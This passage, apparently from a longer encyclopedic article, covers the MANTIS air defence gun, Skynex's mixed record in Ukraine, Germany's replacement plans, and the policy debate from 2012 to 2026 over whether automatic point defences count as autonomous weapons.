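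Großwald presents the figure as an estimate. Its price of €560 per round is also doubtful, because it comes from a contract for Gepard ammunition, and the Gepard would have needed conversion to fire AHEAD rounds. None of this is evidence of how well MANTIS works against mortar bombs.

### Skynex in Ukraine

The closest thing to combat evidence for MANTIS comes from Skynex, which Rheinmetall, like MANTIS, developed from Skyshield. Germany paid for two Skynex systems for Ukraine. Each has four 35 mm revolver guns, a search radar and a control post, all carried on trucks. The guns fire the same kind of airburst ammunition as MANTIS.

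When Rheinmetall presented its results for the third quarter of 2025, its chief executive, Armin Papperger, said that Skynex had shot down Kh-101 and Kalibr cruise missiles as well as Shahed drones (Ukrinform, *Rheinmetall's Skynex proves effective not only against Shahed drones but also Kh-101*). Ukraine's Western Air Command credited one system with destroying eleven Shahed-type drones and a cruise missile in a single battle (Litnarovych, *One Skynex Battle, 12 Russian Targets Down*). Papperger has a commercial interest in Skynex, and air forces at war tend to overcount, but the Ukrainian command had less reason than Rheinmetall to exaggerate the system's performance.

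In early July 2026 the German magazine Stern published details of an internal Ukrainian army report that was far more critical. The report called Skynex "extremely unreliable", according to ntv's *Ukraine bezeichnet Rheinmetall-System Skynex als "äußerst unzuverlässig"* (2026). The incident occurred on 1 April 2026 during a Russian attack on an industrial facility. Romanchenko's *Skynex in Ukraine* summarised the complaints as technical faults, low readiness and a failure to meet the stated specifications.

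The fullest retelling is Valagin (2026), *Немецкая система ПВО Skynex сломалась при виде "Герани"*, in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which has an obvious interest in German weapons failing. In this account, two batteries with eight guns in western Ukraine could not stop a single Geran, the Russian-built version of the Shahed. Three guns and a tracking radar broke down within minutes, with faults including defective hydraulics and a jammed loading mechanism. Only two of the eight guns followed the target, and Valagin does not explain what happened to the other three. Rheinmetall blamed the Ukrainian crews and called the system extremely effective and reliable.

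Both sets of reports can be true, because a gun that shoots down a dozen targets one night can jam on another, particularly after long use in the field. The crew's mistakes may well have contributed, but Rheinmetall, at least in the reply Valagin relays, does not explain how crew error would cause several different mechanical and electronic faults within minutes.

The episode has limited bearing on MANTIS. The two systems share a manufacturer, a gun family and a type of ammunition, so a weakness in the loading mechanism could affect both. But Skynex is newer and uses different radars, and each of its guns has its own tracking sensor, whereas MANTIS depends on two separate sensor units. The targets also differ. A Shahed is a slow, thin-skinned aircraft several metres across, so the successes in Ukraine suggest that MANTIS could protect a Slovak power station against one. They are much weaker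 evidence that it could stop an 82 mm mortar bomb. The failures show that readiness can be a problem, and there is no public record of the Slovak systems' readiness.

### What Germany plans instead

Germany has had no gun system of its own for base air defence since October 2023. The unit that operated MANTIS is converting to IRIS-T SLM, a medium-range missile system, and should have five systems by mid-2027, according to the Bundeswehr's *61 Surface-to-Air Missile Group*. The missiles are intended for use against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. The Bundeswehr still has its 17 warning radars for mortar attacks, so its position is roughly the same as in Gao, where it could sound an alarm but not shoot down the rounds.

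The replacement is supposed to come from NNbS (*Nah- und Nächstbereichsschutz*), a short-range air defence programme. In 2019 the government planned to have a new short-range system by 2031. Großwald reported in May 2025 that one part of NNbS would bring back 35 mm guns against rockets and drone swarms, with deliveries from 2028. Its headline used the word "approves", but the article said Germany had not yet selected a weapon. It considered the most likely candidates to be the gun used in Skynex and an updated version of MANTIS, which Germany gave away in 2023. Analysts were circulating a figure of four units, which had not been officially confirmed.

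The mobile part of the plan is the Skyranger 30, a 30 mm gun turret on an armoured vehicle that can travel with troops. It is running late. In autumn 2026 a Rheinmetall representative called trials of the Skyranger unsuccessful, according to the headline of a Ukrainian news item, Bagnet's *Представник концерну Rheinmetall назвав невдалими випробування зенітних комплексів Skyranger*.

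## The argument over whether MANTIS is an autonomous weapon, 2012–2026

MANTIS entered the international debate over autonomous weapons in November 2012, the month the German air force received it. Few dispute that, once an operator activates it, the system detects, selects and fires on targets while the operator watches. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, and governments, campaigners and researchers have used several.

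### In, on or out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, was an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by the part a person plays. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it needs no human input. The report counts out-of-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous", along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is too limited to matter.

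The report briefly discusses MANTIS, grouping it with the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missiles as "automatic weapons defense systems". Human Rights Watch knew that the MANTIS operator monitored the process, but could not establish whether the operator could also override it. The report considers a human on the loop if they can override the weapon, and out of the loop if they cannot. According to Watts and Bode, operators can shut MANTIS down quickly, which puts the human on the loop. But MANTIS can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target, and Human Rights Watch doubted that a veto in so short a time means much, because people tend to trust an automated system even when it is wrong. MANTIS could therefore count as fully autonomous under the report's definition.

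Human Rights Watch nevertheless concluded that these defences fall short of full autonomy, using a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Sharkey calls a robot automatic if it runs through a pre-programmed sequence or works in a structured environment, like an arm that paints cars in a factory. An autonomous robot is also programmed, but it works in an open environment and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. MANTIS does not fit neatly into the automatic category. Its program is probably fixed, but it aims using sensor data, and the sky over a military camp is much less structured than a factory because it contains birds, drones and aircraft.

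The loop categories are still in use, but they are not always defined the same way. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the 2012 definition and acknowledges the appeal of such a simple picture. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) classes a weapon that picks a target and waits for a person's approval as "on the loop", whereas the 2012 definition puts that person in the loop. MANTIS in automatic mode does not wait for approval, so it is on the loop under both definitions.

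### The American directive

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive does not apply to the Bundeswehr, but MANTIS would meet its definition of an autonomous weapon.

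MANTIS would probably also be an uncontroversial autonomous weapon. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend an occupied site or a crewed vehicle against attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The 2012 exemption did not cover selecting humans as targets, and the January 2023 revision limited it to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Defending a camp against mortar fire fits the exemption in both versions.

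Unlike *Losing Humanity*, the American approach separates the question of whether a weapon is autonomous from the question of whether anyone should object to it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the same position. It describes Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles as weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades, and criticises the political debate for often treating such functions as a future development.

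### The German distinction between automatic and autonomous

In 2014 the Bundeswehr adopted a concept that separates automatic weapons from autonomous ones, and the army still used it in a 2019 position paper on artificial intelligence. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, criticised the concept before a Bundestag subcommittee on 6 November 2019. In his written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), he said the Bundeswehr imagined autonomous weapons as machines that assess situations, act, formulate new rules for themselves and behave unpredictably.

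Sauer objected that only people assess and act, and that no army like the Bundeswehr would field a weapon that made up its own rules. The threshold is so high that hardly any real weapon could reach it, and MANTIS does not. According to Bode and Watts, Britain's defence ministry similarly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and a House of Lords committee found that this limited Britain's part in the international debate. A government with such a definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it owns and buy every weapon it plans to.

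Sauer proposed judging a weapon's autonomy by what it does after activation, whatever technology it contains. A weapon is fully autonomous by his test if it finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it, engages it and assesses the result, all without human control. The Red Cross calls selecting and engaging the "critical functions", and most of the debate is about those two. Sauer told the Bundestag that defences are fully autonomous if they shoot down incoming munitions without human intervention, even though they do not depend on what people now call AI.

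Sauer did not name MANTIS, but the description fits it, because in automatic mode the system performs both critical functions. Only the last step, assessing the result, is undocumented, and this hardly affects the argument because the assessment comes after the gun has fired.

Sauer also concluded that full autonomy is neither new nor a problem in itself. On this view, shooting down munitions raises no legal or ethical concerns and only negligible security concerns, so it would be wrong to see an "autonomy problem" in defences that nobody had objected to. Sauer did see risks in battles escalating at machine speed, the erosion of the laws of war, and machines killing people without any human judgement. Sauer wanted the Bundeswehr to write rules on who controls which step of an attack, and in what circumstances.

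A year later, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag also found the German distinction hard to maintain. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the official summary of its study, describes "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" as a continuum of growing complexity without clear borders. But it also identifies a weakness in definitions based on function. If "autonomous" just means working without constant human control, a landmine that explodes under a certain weight qualifies, although its mechanism is very simple.

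In the full study, Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl use MANTIS to show that a definition based on technology cannot separate defensive from offensive use. The radar, computer and gun that protect a camp from mortar bombs could also shoot down aircraft in support of an attack. Any rule that permits defensive use but restricts offensive use has to refer to the target and the circumstances.

### The case for an exemption

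The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, argued in 2020 that defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome should not fall under a ban. According to Bode and Watts, the campaign considered these systems to be under "meaningful human control" because they "operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", fire at munitions and not at people, and can be overridden. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 to mean more than pressing a button whenever a computer suggests it. Together with the points made by Human Rights Watch and Sauer, the argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

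The best argument in defence of MANTIS is that its targets are objects. The main moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and the main legal one is that it cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or recognise someone who is surrendering. Neither objection applies when the target is a mortar bomb. If MANTIS fires at a bird by mistake, it wastes ammunition. Human Rights Watch pointed out that even a successful interception can drop fragments on people below, but this is equally true if a human fires the gun.

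The fixed site also helps because a crew that stays in one place can learn the local air traffic, agree procedures with the nearest airport and limit where the guns may fire. Operators of an armed drone searching a large area have much less opportunity to do this. But a crew at a fixed site still cannot control what flies past. Camp Castor in Mali lay next to an airport, and the Bundeswehr used only the sensors there.

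The third premise, that people are too slow, explains why a camp needs automatic fire but does not show that automatic fire is acceptable. A designer of fast offensive weapons could use the same argument. Bode and Watts call the demand for ever faster reactions a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because it keeps creating reasons for more automation. This worry is reasonable for missiles and aircraft, which designers keep making faster, but it applies less to mortar bombs, whose flight time stays the same whatever the defenders install.

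The final premise, that a person supervises, is hard to reconcile with the third, because an operator who is too slow to order each shot is usually too slow to stop one. Meaningful supervision therefore depends on the decision to switch automatic fire on or off. That decision can give the crew real control if they make it with good information and review it often, but much less if automatic fire stays on for weeks, as the sensors did in Gao.

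### Aircraft with people on board

MANTIS is also meant to engage manned aircraft and, according to Watts and Bode, cruise missiles. The exemption is hardest to defend for manned aircraft, because there are people inside the target. The American exemption is of limited help here, because a crewed aircraft can be seen as equipment or as a group of people.

In a footnote, Sauer considered a similar case, in which so many missiles and aircraft attack a frigate at once that the crew cannot distinguish cruise missiles from manned planes without risking their own lives. Sauer argued that self-protection then comes first and that autonomous fire against all the attackers is legitimate. Outside such emergencies, when a force itself starts an attack, Sauer wanted a human to decide on every engagement and answer for it.

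This answer is plausible for a ship in a major war, but it fits poorly with the missions for which Germany bought MANTIS. The insurgents who fired rockets at the camps in Afghanistan and Mali had no air force. Almost any manned aircraft near those camps would have been friendly or civilian, so the frigate's dilemma would not have arisen and automatic fire at aircraft would have had little military purpose. Slovakia is closer to Sauer's example because it borders a country under Russian air attack. Even there, the argument covers only a mass attack in wartime, not an unidentified object approaching a power station at night in peacetime.

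Limiting automatic fire to falling projectiles would remove most of the difficulty, but neither Germany nor Slovakia is publicly known to have adopted such a rule.

### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts see problems in existing air defences. Their study, published with the British organisation Drone Wars UK, draws on their catalogue and on several cases in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that decades of small upgrades have left operators watching weapons they once controlled. In their view, states have silently accepted this as normal, which undermines the talks on autonomous weapons before any treaty exists.

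Their most detailed evidence is about Patriot, an American missile system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members. These were two of the system's eleven engagements in that campaign. In the British case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired.

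The crew's preparation was part of the problem. As the US Army became more confident in Patriot's automatic mode during the 1990s, it reduced operators' training and experience. It had also known for years that the identification system worked badly. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who spent much of his career on Patriot, wrote that the legal requirement for human control could amount to "having a warm body at the system's control station". After the accidents, the Army required crews to get specific authorisation from the air force's controlling authority before firing. Hawley judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because crews have no time to seek authorisation when a ballistic missile is approaching.

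The Patriot case is good evidence against relying on a supervisor, because the crew had a minute to think and still accepted the computer's mistake, while a MANTIS operator has a few seconds. It is weaker evidence that MANTIS would make the same mistake. A diving jet and an anti-radiation missile can look alike on radar because both are fast and powered, but software is much less likely to confuse a mortar bomb with an aircraft. The case is more worrying when MANTIS is used against the other targets on its list. Iranian officers, for example, said that the crew who shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020 had mistaken it for a cruise missile.

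Other accidents show that keeping a person in charge of each shot does not guarantee safety either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data and held fire. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun hit an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. According to Watts and Bode, the gun was under manual control and the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

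Bode and Watts anticipate this objection, arguing that blaming human error hides how the machines shape what operators know and how much time they have to think. Their argument is convincing for Patriot and at least partly so for the *Vincennes*, where the computer had changed the airliner's track number without the captain knowing. But these cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often supervision works.

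The larger claim, about a new norm, is harder to establish. The record shows that many states operate such defences and that few have questioned the operators' role, but not that those states would accept the same role in a weapon that seeks out people. The American directive is evidence against such a norm, since it exempts close defence and requires special approval for most other autonomous weapons. But planners do not always separate these uses. Deveraux (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, treats protection as one of three lasting missions for lethal autonomous weapons, alongside attacking critical targets and denying terrain to an enemy.

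Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choice. A well-trained MANTIS crew could meet the first two conditions, but nobody can meet the third in the 4.5 seconds between detection and firing. If the rule applied to each shot, it would end automatic fire against mortar bombs, and soldiers would have to rely on an alarm and a bunker. The rule would be demanding but workable if it applied instead to the decision to activate the system.

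### Treaty proposals and the Geneva talks

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, which would clearly include MANTIS. It mentions Iron Dome and Phalanx as existing weapons with some autonomy. The organisation no longer relies on the word "automatic" to distinguish such defences from autonomous weapons.

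MANTIS would not necessarily be illegal under the proposed bans, which apply to weapons that work without meaningful human control and to weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would have to meet rules on, for example, the operator's understanding, the ability to intervene, the types of target, and the area and duration of use. MANTIS firing at mortar bombs over a camp for the length of an attack would probably comply. Leaving it on indefinitely, or letting it fire automatically at aircraft, would be much harder to justify. Since 2023 these obligations would have fallen on Slovakia as the operator.

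States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts particular weapons. The title of the CCW's expert group refers to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which makes it easy to treat a gun from 2012, such as MANTIS, as outside its scope. In 2020 the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag found broad agreement among the member states that no weapon should decide on force against people without human intervention. This agreement did not address force against mortar bombs, and the states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

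The group has since worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The May 2025 version essentially describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. That is close to the American definition and would include MANTIS. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the draft also refers to whether people who work with such systems can exercise proper judgement, the concern the Patriot accidents raised.

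Germany's governing parties agreed in 2018 to seek a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons, but Sauer told the Bundestag a year later that German diplomats were not asking for a binding treaty in Geneva. In 2022 Germany, France and several other European states proposed that countries rule out autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. A MANTIS that a crew activates and supervises would be regulated under this proposal.

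The CCW's member states asked the expert group to prepare by consensus elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 Review Conference. A single government that relies on automatic air defence can therefore block wording that would restrict it. This is one reason Human Rights Watch, which counts at least 129 countries in favour of a binding treaty, wants negotiations in a forum that decides by vote.
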